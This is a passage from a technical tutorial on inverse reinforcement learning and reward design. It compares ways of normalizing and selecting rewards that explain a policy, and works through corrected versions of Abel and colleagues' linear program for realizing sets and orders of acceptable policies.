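**A bound on each entry.** Limiting every entry to between −1 and 1 keeps the optimum finite but excludes no degenerate reward, so the objective has to exclude them. The size of the bound hardly matters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) advises users to choose any positive number, because it changes the size of the nonzero entries and not their positions. Changing the shape of the bound can move the optimum. In Example B, the largest margin is at (−1, 1) when entries must lie between −1 and 1, but at (0, 1) when they must lie between 0 and 1. A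 bound on one side only may not keep the optimum finite. Parr's slides write the constraint as R(s) ≤ Rmax, which, taken literally, leaves Example B unbounded because lowering x always widens the gap.

**A fixed margin with the smallest norm.** Alice requires every gap to be at least 1 and minimizes the size of R. This is equivalent to the previous program up to scaling, because dividing a reward of size 1 and smallest gap m > 0 by m gives a reward of size 1/m and smallest gap 1. Maximizing the margin therefore also minimizes the size. The fixed margin rules out constant rewards and partial ties, but the answer still depends on how we measure size. In Example B, minimizing the largest absolute entry gives (−0.5, 0.5). Minimizing the sum of absolute entries doesn't determine a single reward, because (0, 1), (−1, 0) and every point on the line between them have a sum of 1. Both versions are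 linear programs. Minimizing the sum of squares also gives (−0.5, 0.5), but it requires a quadratic program.

**Requiring non-negative entries that sum to 1** excludes the zero reward but allows the constant reward, which gives every state-action pair the same value. Kim and colleagues (2026) use this normalization and name the constant reward as an example of a degenerate reward that remains. Example B has four state-action pairs, so a state-only reward (x, y) must satisfy 2x + 2y = 1. The feasible rewards then run from the constant (0.25, 0.25) to (0, 0.5).

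**A fixed total slack.** Kamoutsi and colleagues normalize the slack instead of the reward. They minimize a cost c, with u in the role of the state values, and write the expected next value as an operator, so that their constraint is

```
∫ (c − T*u)(x, a) d(x, a) = 1

with (T*u)(x, a) = u(x) − γ × [expected u at the next state]
```

where x is the state and the integral runs over all states and actions. With c = −R and u = −v, the integrand is the slack from the first section. In a finite environment the constraint therefore becomes

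```
sum over (s, a) of { v(s) − R(s, a) − γ × [sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) v(s')] } = 1
```

Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that requiring the total slack to equal 1 excludes all constant rewards, including zero. Under a constant reward, the optimal state values satisfy every constraint with equality, so the total slack is 0. The same reasoning excludes every reward that consists only of a shaping term.

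The proof has a gap, though. It shows that the slack is zero wherever the process can start, then concludes that its integral over the whole space is zero. In a finite environment with a single start state, this conclusion holds if some policy can reach every state. Otherwise it can fail, as it does when Example B is given a third state that no action leads to and from which both actions lead to s0. With zero reward, v can be 0 in s0 and s1 and 0.5 in the new state. The Bellman inequalities then hold, v(s0) equals the policy's value of 0, and the two actions in the new state each have a slack of 0.5. The total slack is 1, so the zero reward is not ruled out.

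Even when every state is reachable, a single pair can account for the whole total of 1. For policy 11 in Example A, the constraint sets g0 + g1 = 1, where g0 and g1 are the amounts by which the reward for a1 exceeds the reward for a2 in s0 and s1. This allows g0 = 1 and g1 = 0, which makes policy 12 tie with the target. In Example B, however, the two unused pairs each have slack 0.9(y − x), so the constraint sets y − x to 0.556 and the target is strictly best.

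| Normalization | Zero reward | Other constant rewards | Ties with some policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries between −1 and 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Every gap at least 1, smallest norm | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Non-negative entries summing to 1 | excluded | one allowed | allowed |
| Total slack of 1, every state reachable | excluded | excluded | allowed |

### Ng and Russell's objective

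Ng and Russell's own rule adds up, over all states, the gap to the best alternative action, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. Zhu and colleagues restate it in full, and as a linear program it is

```
maximize    [sum over s of t(s)] − λ × [sum over s of u(s)]
subject to  gap(s, a) ≥ t(s) ≥ 0     for every s and every a other than π(s)
            −u(s) ≤ R(s) ≤ u(s)      for every s
            u(s) ≤ Rmax              for every s
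```

At the optimum, t(s) is the smallest gap in state s and u(s) is the absolute value of R(s). The sum of the u(s) is the L1 norm of the reward, which Ng and Russell penalize because they want a simple reward, one that is zero in most states. The number λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of this penalty relative to the gaps. Parr's slides give a slightly different objective that sums the gaps to all the other actions instead of using only the smallest. The two objectives agree when each state has two actions. With three or more, one very bad action can make Parr's sum large even if another action ties with the policy's own.

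In Example B both gaps are y − x, so with entries between −1 and 1 the objective is

```
2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|)
```

Raising y from 0 to 1 changes the objective by 2 − λ, and so does lowering x from 0 to −1. If λ is below 2, both changes increase the objective, and the solution is (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, both decrease it, so the solution is zero and the program returns a degenerate reward even though good ones exist.

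Zhu and colleagues give a general formula for a value of λ at and above which R = 0 is optimal. The formula uses J(R), the negative of the sum of the smallest gaps. If J has a gradient at R = 0, the value is the largest absolute entry of that gradient. If J has a kink there, the value is the smallest such number over all subgradients, which are the slopes of linear functions that touch J at R = 0 and never exceed it. In Example B, J is 2x − 2y and its gradient is (2, −2), so the value is 2.

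They suggest searching for a λ just below this threshold to find the simplest nonzero reward. This doesn't work as intended in Example B. At λ = 1.99 the solution is still (−1, 1), which has two nonzero entries and scores 0.02, while the simpler reward (0, 1) scores 0.01. The simpler reward is optimal only at exactly λ = 2, where it ties with zero and with every other reward that has x between −1 and 0 and y between 0 and 1. If Alice requires non-negative entries, she gets (0, 1) for every λ below 2.

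A zero solution can also mean that no reward works. For "stay, stay" in Example B, x must equal y, all gaps are zero, and any positive λ makes zero the only solution. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is likely when someone pursues several conflicting subgoals in turn, so that no single reward explains the whole record. Their remedy is to split the record into stretches and fit a separate reward to each. One can find out which of the two causes is responsible by running the margin program from earlier in this section, which has no λ.

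### One reward, several margins

Ng and Russell measure gaps in expected next-state value. Others use action values or start-state values, and the gaps differ even for the same reward. In Example B with x = 0 and y = 1, the target policy has value 9 from s0 and 10 from s1.

The gap in next-state value is therefore 10 − 9 = 1 in both states. The gap in action value is 0.9, because the next state's value is discounted by γ. For start-state values, we compare whole policies. Changing only the action in s0 gives "stay, stay", which is worth 0, so the gap is 9. Changing only the action in s1 gives "move, move", which is worth 4.74, so the gap is 4.26.

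The gap formula from the first section connects the last two measures. Each discounted visit to a state-action pair that the target doesn't use lowers the start-state value by the action-value gap at that pair. The policy "stay, stay" makes 10 such visits, while "move, move" makes 4.737, because it spends the rest of its time in s0, where it acts as the target does. So two mistakes with the same action-value gap can lower the start-state value by different amounts, depending on how often the agent makes them.

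"A margin of 1" can thus mean y − x ≥ 1 in next-state value, y − x ≥ 1.11 in action value, or y − x ≥ 0.235 in start-state value over both one-change policies. Measuring Ng and Russell's gaps in action values also changes the objective to 1.8(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|) and lowers the threshold for λ to 1.8. At λ = 1.9, the rule therefore gives zero with action values but (−1, 1) with next-state values.

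In Example B, these differences affect only the scale. Every state-only reward with y > x ranks the policies in the same order, because each policy's value is 10x plus (y − x) times its visits to s1. In Example A, the choice of margin can change the ranking. With policy 11 as the target, policy 12 loses 4.737 g1 and policy 21 loses 5.263 g0. If Alice asks for the smallest reward with an action-value margin of 1, she gets g0 = g1 = 1, and policy 12 comes second. If she asks for a start-state margin of 1, she gets g0 = 0.19 and g1 = 0.211, and policies 12 and 21 tie for second place.

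### Other selection rules

**The largest worst-case margin.** *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) measures the margin in start-state value. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and a policy's "feature expectations" are its expected discounted feature totals. If there is one feature per state, these are the state visits. The method starts a collection with an arbitrary policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest possible margin t, and adds an optimal policy for those weights. It stops when t falls below a tolerance. Finding the weights is a quadratic program because the method limits the sum of their squares. Limiting each weight instead would make the program linear.

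The final weights needn't be a good reward. In Example B, suppose the first policy is "stay, stay", with 10 visits to s0 and none to s1. The expert has 1 and 9, so the best weights are proportional to (−1, 1), and the expert's own policy is optimal for them. Once that policy is in the collection, the expert can't outperform it under any weights, so t is 0 and zero weights are as good as any others. This is harmless for Abbeel and Ng, who want a policy that performs like the expert's and say their method doesn't necessarily recover the true reward, but Alice would have to leave her target out of the comparison.

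No fixed start-state margin can hold against all randomized policies, because a randomized policy that almost always acts like the target policy earns almost the same value. The target would therefore have to be compared with deterministic policies only.

**A loss-scaled margin.** *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) treats the choice of a cost function as a prediction problem over whole policies. As *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) summarizes it, the teacher's example must cost less than any other policy by a margin that grows with a loss, which measures how far the other policy departs from the example.

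Suppose the loss is δ for each discounted visit to a pair the target never uses. The condition is then

```
R · ρ ≥ R · ρ' + δ × [visits of ρ' to unused pairs]   for every policy ρ'
```

The right-hand side of each inequality is the value of ρ' when every unused pair gives an extra reward of δ, so the target must remain optimal even with that bonus on the alternatives. By the duality conditions, this holds exactly when some v satisfies v(s0) = R · ρ and the Bellman inequalities, with slack of at least δ at every unused pair. The infinitely many inequalities therefore reduce to the program from the previous section with δ added to some of its constraints. Kim and colleagues (2026) impose the same requirement as a "coverage-based penalty" and extend it to several imperfect demonstrators by applying the margin only to pairs that none of them visits.

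With δ = 1 in Example B, the inequality for "stay, stay" is 9(y − x) ≥ 10 and the one for "move, move" is 4.263(y − x) ≥ 4.737. Both reduce to y − x ≥ 1.11, the same condition as an action-value margin of 1. Unlike a fixed start-state margin, this margin can hold against randomized policies, because the required loss in value is small for a policy that rarely departs from the target.

**The return gap over a baseline.** Kim and colleagues (2024) choose the feasible reward that maximizes the difference in start-state value between the expert and a policy known to be worse. This objective is linear and needs only one comparison. They suggest a uniformly random policy as the baseline, since it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are equally rewarding. The 2026 paper uses the same objective with the average of several demonstrators in place of the expert, and notes that the solution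 need not be unique.

That comparison rules out ties between the target and the baseline, but not between the target and other policies. In Example A the random policy divides its visits equally between a1 and a2, so policy 11 beats it by 2.632 g0 + 2.368 g1. With entries between −1 and 1, as in the 2024 paper, the optimum is g0 = g1 = 2, and policy 11 is strictly best. With non-negative entries that sum to 1, as in the 2026 paper, the optimum puts the whole amount on the pair with the largest coefficient, a1 in s0. This gives g0 = 1 and g1 = 0, the degenerate reward from the beginning of this section, under which policies 11 and 12 tie. Requiring a slack of at least δ at unused pairs breaks the tie. The optimum is then g0 = 1 − δ and g1 = δ, for any δ up to one half, but Alice has to choose δ.

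Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the centroid, or average, of the feasible rewards instead of an extreme one. The centroid of a convex set with nonempty interior lies in that interior, so it avoids the ties on the boundary. The paper derives closed formulas for the centroid under three models of how behaviour depends on the reward, including exact optimality. The formulas require no optimization and depend only on the expert's policy and which states it visits.

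The explicit formula for state-action rewards shows how the transition probabilities can drop out of the average reward. If V ranges evenly over values centred on 0 and each penalty ranges evenly from 0 to 2, the average V is 0 and the average penalty is 1. The average reward is then 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others, which Alice could write down without knowing the environment. If we limit the entries of the reward instead of V and the penalties, the average can be different. For state-only rewards in Example B with entries between −1 and 1, the feasible set is a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and its centroid is (−1/3, 1/3). With entries between 0 and 1, the centroid is (1/3, 2/3). The full feasible set is infinite, so it has an average only after someone has decided where to cut it off or how to weight it.

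The table shows these rules applied to policy 11 in Example A. The first row extends Ng and Russell's rule to rewards that depend on the action, using gaps in action value and λ = 0. The centroid is the average of all feasible rewards with entries between −1 and 1.

| Rule and normalization | g0 | g1 | Loss of policy 12 | Loss of policy 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of smallest gaps, entries within ±1 | 2 | 2 | 9.47 | 10.53 |
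| Largest worst-case start-state margin, entries within ±1 | 1.8 to 2 | 2 | 9.47 | 9.47 to 10.53 |
| Start-state margin of 1, smallest sum of squares | 0.19 | 0.211 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss-scaled margin with δ = 1, smallest sum of squares | 1 | 1 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Gap over random policy, entries within ±1 | 2 | 2 | 9.47 | 10.53 |
| Gap over random policy, non-negative entries summing to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.26 |
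| Centroid, entries within ±1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 3.16 | 3.51 |

In the second row, policy 12 alone determines the worst case, so the rule is indifferent to g0 within a range.

### Whether a policy can justify a rule

One objection is that all of these rules are conventions, because the person who chose the rule determines which reward is singled out. Someone who sees an agent follow policy 11 in Example A learns that g0 and g1 aren't negative. Every pair of positive values leads to the same predicted behaviour, so watching the agent longer in that environment gives no reason to prefer 2 and 2 to 0.19 and 0.211.

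This matters when circumstances change. Suppose a new restriction allows the agent to take a1 in only one of the two states. It will give up a1 where the loss is smaller, so we compare 5.263 g0 with 4.737 g1. Most of the rewards in the table predict policy 12, and the one with equal losses doesn't favour either policy. But if the agent's actual reward has g0 = 0.1 and g1 = 1, it will follow policy 21. Lazzati and Metelli start from this difficulty because they want to carry an expert's behaviour over to new environments and constraints, where rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can lead to different policies. Their centroid is a compromise between those rewards, but it can't add information beyond what the policy and the visited states provide.

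The objection matters much less for Alice because she has no true reward to recover, so she can choose a rule for practical reasons. With a loss-scaled margin, for example, if Bob's policy falls short of the optimum by at most η, his discounted visits to unused pairs can't exceed η/δ. If δ = 1 and η = 0.5, that limit is half a visit out of a total of 10. Scaling up the reward tightens the limit only if η stays fixed. If Bob's errors grow in proportion to the rewards, doubling every entry doubles both η and δ, and the limit stays the same.

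Abbeel and Ng argue that an imitator doesn't need to identify the reward. If the imitator's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's under every reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1, and the true reward is assumed to be one of these. This works in the environment where the expert acted, but in a new one the expert's original feature expectations may be unattainable or no longer desirable, so the imitator needs a reward again.

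Other methods use more evidence to exclude trivial rewards. Kim and colleagues (2024) add human comparisons of recorded sequences as constraints, and the people making these comparisons can also say how much better one sequence is. Requiring the better sequence to earn at least δ more excludes every reward under which the two tie, and δ comes from their judgment rather than the analyst's. The 2026 paper applies the same method to comparisons between demonstrators. If the first is known to beat the second by 0.2 and the second to beat the third by 0.3, then the best and worst policies differ by at least 0.5 under every remaining reward. This evidence rules out constant rewards, although it can still leave many others.

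One can also assume more about how the agent chooses. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects to the common example of a constant reward that explains any behaviour, because the example fails in maximum-entropy models, where the agent values randomness as well as reward. Under a constant reward, such an agent would choose all actions equally often, so any other behaviour rules that reward out. The action frequencies then give information about how much better one action is than another. But this information comes from the assumed model, and it is of little use for a deterministic policy, which such an agent would follow exactly only if the differences in value were infinite.

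Ng and Russell presented their rule only as a heuristic and, according to The Gradient, noted that other heuristics might be useful too. An observer who prefers not to rely on a heuristic can keep the whole feasible set and draw only the conclusions that hold for every reward in it. Linear programming can check these conclusions. To test whether policy 12 is at least as good as policy 22 under every feasible reward, the observer minimizes the value of 12 minus the value of 22 over the set and checks whether the minimum is negative. In Example A the difference is 5.263 g0, which is never negative, so the conclusion holds. The difference between policies 12 and 21 can have either sign, so the observer cannot conclude which is better.

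## A constructive proof: deciding whether a set of policies can be realized

So far Alice has had one policy in mind, but she may accept any of several, such as two safe routes to the same goal. Abel and colleagues let her specify an acceptable set, also called a SOAP ("set of acceptable policies"), which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies. Policies in the set count as good, and all other deterministic policies count as bad. The reward-design problem is to find a Markov reward that realizes a given acceptable set in a given environment, or to report that none exists.

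For a single policy, the earlier reward of 0 for its own actions and −1 for all others works unless another policy differs from it only in states that neither ever visits. Two such policies have the same start-state value under every reward, so no reward can realize a set that contains one and not the other. The method can fail for larger sets even when the agent visits every state. In Example A, policies 12 and 21 together use all four state-action pairs, so no pair is left to penalize. Abel and colleagues instead give a linear program and prove that it finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, provided the reward's entries can be any real numbers.

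### Equal and range realization

There are two standards for success, and both compare start-state values:

```
equal:  V_g(s0) = V_h(s0) > V_b(s0)    for all good g and h and every bad b
range:  V_g(s0) > V_b(s0)              for every good g and every bad b
```

Equal realization requires every good policy to be optimal and every bad policy to be worse. Range realization only requires every good policy to have a higher value than every bad one, so the good policies may differ in value. A reward that satisfies equal realization also satisfies range realization.

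If Bob finds an optimal policy, it is a good one under either standard. Under a range-realizing reward, however, he may always choose the same member of the set, because only the best members are optimal. If he falls short of the optimum, his policy is still in the set as long as it is deterministic and earns more than the best bad policy.

Abel and colleagues treat equal realization as the standard case, because it fits naturally into the policy orders described below. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the 2021 work using the range standard: a reward expresses a set when every good policy has a strictly higher start-state value than every bad one. The choice matters even in Example A, where four policies give 15 possible acceptable sets:

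| Acceptable set | Number of sets | Equal realization | Range realization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | yes | yes |
| Two policies that differ in one state | 4 | yes | yes |
| Two policies that differ in both states | 2 | no | no |
| Three policies | 4 | no | yes |
| All four policies | 1 | yes | yes |

These answers follow from the occupancy rectangle in the earlier sections. A linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope on a whole face, which here is a corner, an edge or the entire rectangle. Equal realization is therefore possible if and only if the set of good policies consists of all the deterministic policies on one face. For range realization, a straight line must separate the good corners from the bad ones. A line can separate one corner from the other three, but not two opposite corners from the other two, a case the next section covers.

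Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves the general version of this separation test. Miura asks for a reward and a threshold c such that every good policy earns at least c and every bad policy earns less. With finitely many policies, this is the same as range realization, since c can be the lowest value among the good policies. Such a reward exists if and only if the convex hull of the good policies' occupancy measures doesn't intersect that of the bad policies'.

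Both standards require every acceptable policy to do well. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, require only that every near-optimal deterministic policy be admissible, so an admissible policy may be far from optimal. They mainly study sets of policies that take only permitted actions in the states they visit. For any such non-empty set, a suitable reward exists, because the designer can pick one admissible policy and make it the best. In Example A, a reward that makes policy 12 strictly optimal would satisfy this requirement for the set {12, 21}, if the tolerance for "near-optimal" is small enough. Their problem is difficult because the new reward must also stay close to a given original one.

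### Algorithm 1 line by line

Abel and colleagues' Algorithm 1 tests for equal realization. Its input is the environment and the list of good policies.

Line 1 computes the fringe, the set of bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. To find it, we change each good policy's action in one state at a time and keep the resulting policies that are not in the acceptable set.

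Lines 2 to 5 compute an occupancy measure for each good policy and each fringe policy by solving the flow equations from the first section. Once the policy is fixed, these equations have one unknown per state.

Lines 6 to 8 build the equality constraints, which require every good policy to have the same start-state value as the first one.

Lines 9 to 11 build the inequality constraints, which require the reference policy's value to exceed each fringe policy's value by at least ε. Comparing the fringe policies with a single good policy is enough because the equality constraints already give all good policies the same value.

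Line 12 passes the constraints to a linear programming solver, which chooses the reward and ε to maximize ε. Lines 13 and 14 return the reward if ε is positive and otherwise report that no suitable reward exists.

With ρ_0 for the occupancy measure of the reference policy, the program is

```
maximize    ε
subject to  R · ρ_g = R · ρ_0          for every other good policy g
            R · ρ_f + ε ≤ R · ρ_0      for every fringe policy f
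            −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1           for every s and a
```

The last line corrects the published program, which puts no bound on the reward. As with the margins in the previous section, scaling up a realizing reward scales up ε. So if a realizing reward exists, the published program has no finite optimum, and a solver may report that the problem is unbounded instead of returning a reward. If none exists, the largest possible ε is 0, which the zero reward attains. The published program can therefore still be used to decide whether a realizing reward exists.

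Any normalization from the previous section that keeps the margin finite without excluding all realizing rewards fixes this. For example, if entries must lie between −1 and 1, dividing any realizing reward by its largest absolute entry gives a reward that satisfies the bound with a positive margin. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) includes this bound in a program for one target policy, with rewards on features of the state. In every state, the action value of the target's action must exceed that of every alternative by at least the margin.

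As a test of the corrected program, take the set {11, 12} in Example A, which an earlier section left with ties to rule out. Changing one action in 11 gives 12 or 21, and changing one action in 12 gives 11 or 22, so the fringe is {21, 22}. As before, g0 and g1 are the amounts by which the reward for a1 exceeds the reward for a2 in s0 and s1. The constraints become

```
equality, 12 against 11:      4.737 g1 = 0
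inequality, 21 against 11:    5.263 g0 ≥ ε
inequality, 22 against 11:    5.263 g0 + 4.737 g1 ≥ ε
```

The bound on the entries limits g0 to 2, so the optimum is ε = 10.53. One reward that attains it gives 1 for a1 in s0, −1 for a2 in s0, and 0 for both actions in s1. Both good policies then earn 5.26 and both bad ones earn −5.26.

The algorithm needs a special case for when Alice accepts every deterministic policy. The fringe is then empty and ε doesn't appear in any constraint, so the program is unbounded even with the bound on the reward. The zero reward is a correct answer here. For every smaller acceptable set, the fringe has at least one member, since changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into any other.

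The range version drops the equalities. Abel and colleagues' proof compares each good policy with each fringe policy, which takes one inequality per pair. Miura's threshold suggests a shorter program with one extra unknown, c:

```
maximize    ε
subject to  R · ρ_g ≥ c                for every good policy g
            R · ρ_f + ε ≤ c            for every fringe policy f
            −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1           for every s and a
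```

This program has one inequality per policy, apart from the bounds, and the same optimal ε. Abel and colleagues also use ε in their definition of range realization, where it is the amount by which a good policy may fall short of the optimum. In these programs, ε is always the gap in start-state value between good and bad policies.

### Why comparing with the fringe is enough

Both programs leave out most bad policies. In the 4-by-3 grid world from the first section, a single acceptable policy has 262,143 bad alternatives, and only 27 of them are in the fringe.

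Leaving out constraints can't exclude a correct answer, because every fringe policy is bad and so any reward that realizes the set satisfies all the fringe constraints. It remains to prove that any reward satisfying the fringe constraints also puts the remaining bad policies below the good ones.

The proof relies on policy improvement. Suppose a policy has action values Q and state values V, and some action a has Q(s, a) > V(s) in state s. Switching to a in that state is an improving change. Mansour and Singh (2013), in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, state the standard facts that an improving change lowers no state's value and raises at least one, and that every policy that isn't optimal from every state has an improving change. A sequence of improving changes therefore never visits the same policy twice, as *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (2010) notes. Since there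 are finitely many policies, every such sequence ends at a policy that is optimal from every state.

Abel and colleagues describe each policy in the sequence as one that "strictly dominates" the one before. This is true if it means that the value of some state goes up. But the constraints concern the start-state value, which may not change at all. The gap formula from the first section gives the exact amount. If the change is to action a in state s, then

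```
new V(s0) − old V(s0) = [new policy's discounted visits to s] × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]
```

The right-hand side is zero if the new policy never visits s. In Example B with a reward of 0 in s0 and 1 in s1, the policy "stay, move" is worth 0 from s0 and 1 from s1. Changing its action in s1 gives "stay, stay", which is worth 10 from s1 but still 0 from s0, because an agent that starts in s0 never leaves it. The next change, to "move, stay", raises the start-state value from 0 to 9.

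The published argument also picks one optimal policy and follows an improving sequence of policies from a bad policy to that one. When several policies are optimal, the sequence may end at a different one. We can fix both problems by requiring only that the start-state value never falls, and by treating ties separately. The repaired proof has three steps, which all assume a reward that satisfies the fringe constraints.

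**Some good policy is optimal from every state.** We start from any good policy and make improving changes one state at a time. Suppose one of these changes leads from a good policy to a bad one. The bad policy differs from the good one in a single state, so it belongs to the fringe, and the constraints make its start-state value strictly lower. But an improving change can't lower any state's value. So every policy in the sequence is good, including the last, which is optimal from every state. We call it g*.

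**Every bad policy has a path to g\*.** Starting from any bad policy b, we again make improving changes until we reach a policy b* that is optimal from every state. If b* isn't g*, we replace its actions with those of g* one state at a time. Mansour and Singh note that an environment with a given reward may have several optimal policies, but its optimal state values and action values are unique. Both b* and g* therefore choose only actions whose optimal action value equals the optimal state value. Each policy between them does the same, so it is optimal too. The start-state value never falls along the path from b through b* to g*.

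The path begins with a bad policy and ends with a good one, so somewhere a bad policy f comes immediately before a good one. These two policies differ in one state, so f is in the fringe. The start-state value of b is at most that of f, and f is strictly worse than every good policy, so b is too.

In the example above, suppose the acceptable set contains only "move, stay", which is worth 9. Its fringe is "stay, stay", worth 0, and "move, move", worth 4.74. The program doesn't check "stay, move", but the path from that policy runs through "stay, stay", so "stay, move" can't be worth more than 0.

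The path has to change one state at a time. Many versions of policy iteration, the algorithm that repeats such improvements, change several states at once and can skip the fringe. In Example A with g0 and g1 both positive, such an algorithm can go from 22 to 11 in one step. If 11 is the only good policy, the fringe is {12, 21}, and the algorithm passes through neither. *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, a 2012 paper, shows that the simplex method for the ordinary forward problem, where the reward is known, does improve the policy one state at a time. Mansour and Singh report that single-state improvement can take on the order of 2^n steps in an environment with n states and two actions, if an adversary chooses the order of the changes. The path's length does not affect Alice's program, because the proof only needs the path to exist.

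The proof also shows that the fringe contains a policy whose start-state value is the highest of any bad policy, so the program's ε is the true margin over every bad policy. For a single target policy, this result is older than Algorithm 1. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that a policy beats all others by at least ε exactly when it beats each of its one-change neighbours by at least ε. According to Banihashem and colleagues, the 2020 work assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability. Under that assumption, each improving change raises the start-state value, so successive policies never tie.

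Another consequence is a quick test that can rule out some sets without a linear program, though it can't show that a set is realizable. If a reward realizes the set, any single-state change that improves an acceptable policy gives another acceptable policy, and the optimal policies are connected to one another by single-state changes. Alice can therefore get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing one state at a time without leaving the set. If the set is disconnected under such changes, as {12, 21} is in Example A, no reward realizes it under either standard.

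### The size of the fringe

Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of good policies, which is too small. A policy can be changed in any of |S| states, to any of |A| − 1 other actions, so |S|(|A| − 1) policies differ from it in exactly one state. For k good policies, the correct bound is k|S|(|A| − 1).

The mistake doesn't show in Example A, because with two states and two actions both formulas give 2 per good policy. In the grid world, one policy has 9 × 3 = 27 neighbours, while the published bound allows 4. Abel and colleagues' experiments mostly use environments with four states and three actions, where one policy has 8 neighbours and the published bound allows 3.

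The correction doesn't change the conclusion that the program has polynomial size. The version that compares all pairs needs at most k²|S|(|A| − 1) inequalities, and the threshold version needs at most k + k|S|(|A| − 1), not counting the bounds on the reward. Both numbers are polynomial in the size of the environment and the number of good policies, k, although k can be very large.

The fringe shortcut depends on every policy being either good or bad. Miura allows a third group that Alice doesn't care about, so the policies between a bad policy and a good one may all belong to that group. If Alice wants 11 to beat 22 in Example A and doesn't care about 12 and 21, the good policy has no bad neighbours, and she has to compare 11 with 22 directly. In general, her comparisons have to include every bad policy she lists.

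### Three acceptable policies in Example A

Abel and colleagues use the set {11, 12, 21} to show that range realization is strictly easier than equal realization. Alice accepts any policy that takes a1 at least once in the cycle, so the only bad policy is 22. Policy 22 is also the only policy in the fringe, since it differs from 12 only in s0 and from 21 only in s1.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 in both states. The values are

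| Policy | Visits rewarded with 1 | Start-state value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | s0 and s1 | 10 |
| 12 | s0 only | 5.26 |
| 21 | s1 only | 4.74 |
| 22 (bad) | none | 0 |

Every good policy has a higher value than policy 22, so the reward range-realizes the set with a margin of 4.74. In the published proof, each good policy gets at least half the maximum value, which would be 5 here. Policy 21 falls just short because its first reward comes one step later.

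The range program finds a larger margin under its bound on the reward. Policy 12 beats policy 22 by 5.263 g0, policy 21 beats policy 22 by 4.737 g1, and policy 11 beats policy 22 by the sum of the two. Since neither g0 nor g1 can exceed 2, the largest possible ε is 9.47. A reward of 1 for a1 and −1 for a2, for example, achieves this.

For equal realization, Algorithm 1 adds two equalities. Setting the values of 11 and 12 equal gives g1 = 0, and setting those of 11 and 21 equal gives g0 = 0. All four policies then tie, the largest ε is 0, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists. One can check this answer without rerunning the program, because every Markov reward in Example A satisfies

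```
V_11(s0) + V_22(s0) = V_12(s0) + V_21(s0)
```

Both sides count each action in each state once, so if three of the four values are equal, the fourth must equal them too. The published proof's conclusion is correct, but its claim that a tie between 12 and 21 alone forces 22 to the same value is false. With g0 = 0.9 and g1 = 1, policies 12 and 21 both have values 4.74 higher than 22. Equal realization is impossible because 11 must also tie with 12 and 21.

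This kind of certificate exists whenever the equal version fails. By linear programming duality, some weighted average of the fringe occupancy measures then equals a combination of the good ones, with weights that sum to 1 but may be negative. In the example, the occupancy measure of 22 equals that of 12 plus that of 21 minus that of 11. If all good policies have the same value, the combination has that value too, so at least one fringe policy must have at least that value.

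A negative answer helps Alice diagnose the problem. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using the algorithms to identify cases where the given state representation may be insufficient for the task. Alice can then add information to the state or, in this example, she could settle for range realization.

### Orders on policies and on trajectories

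An acceptable set only divides policies into two groups. Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a goal and a fire, where specifying only the best behaviour doesn't distinguish between walking straight into the fire and staying at the start. They therefore let Alice define a partial order on the deterministic policies, so she can rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and leave others unranked.

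The program for policy orders has one constraint for each comparison that Alice states:

```
maximize    ε
subject to  R · ρ_i ≥ R · ρ_j + ε      whenever Alice ranks i above j
            R · ρ_i = R · ρ_j          whenever Alice ranks i and j as equal
            −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1           for every s and a
```

A positive ε again means the reward realizes the order. Abel and colleagues introduce ε to rule out the zero reward. The published version again omits the bound on the reward.

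In Example A, suppose Alice wants 11 above 12, 12 above 21, and 21 above 22. The first and third comparisons both require 4.737 g1 ≥ ε, and the second requires 5.263 g0 − 4.737 g1 ≥ ε. The optimum is g0 = 2 and g1 = 1.11, which gives ε = 5.26. With rewards of 1 and −1 in s0 and 0.556 and −0.556 in s1, the values are 7.89, 2.63, −2.63 and −7.89, so the policies are evenly spaced. The reward of 1 and 0 from the previous example produces the same order, but the value of 12 exceeds that of 21 by only 0.53.

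Equal realization is the special case with two groups, in which all good policies tie and rank above every bad one. Alice could also write range realization as a list of comparisons by ranking each good policy above each bad one and leaving the good ones unranked among themselves. In both cases the full list includes every bad policy, so Algorithm 1 does much less work by using only the fringe. This isn't possible for policy orders in general, because they can leave policies unranked.

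In a related result that Abel and Ho describe, Michael Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. The result also covers policies that depend on the whole history and environments that the agent observes only partially. The axioms describe all representable preferences, while Alice's program checks whether a reward exists for one finite list of comparisons in one environment and, if so, produces it.

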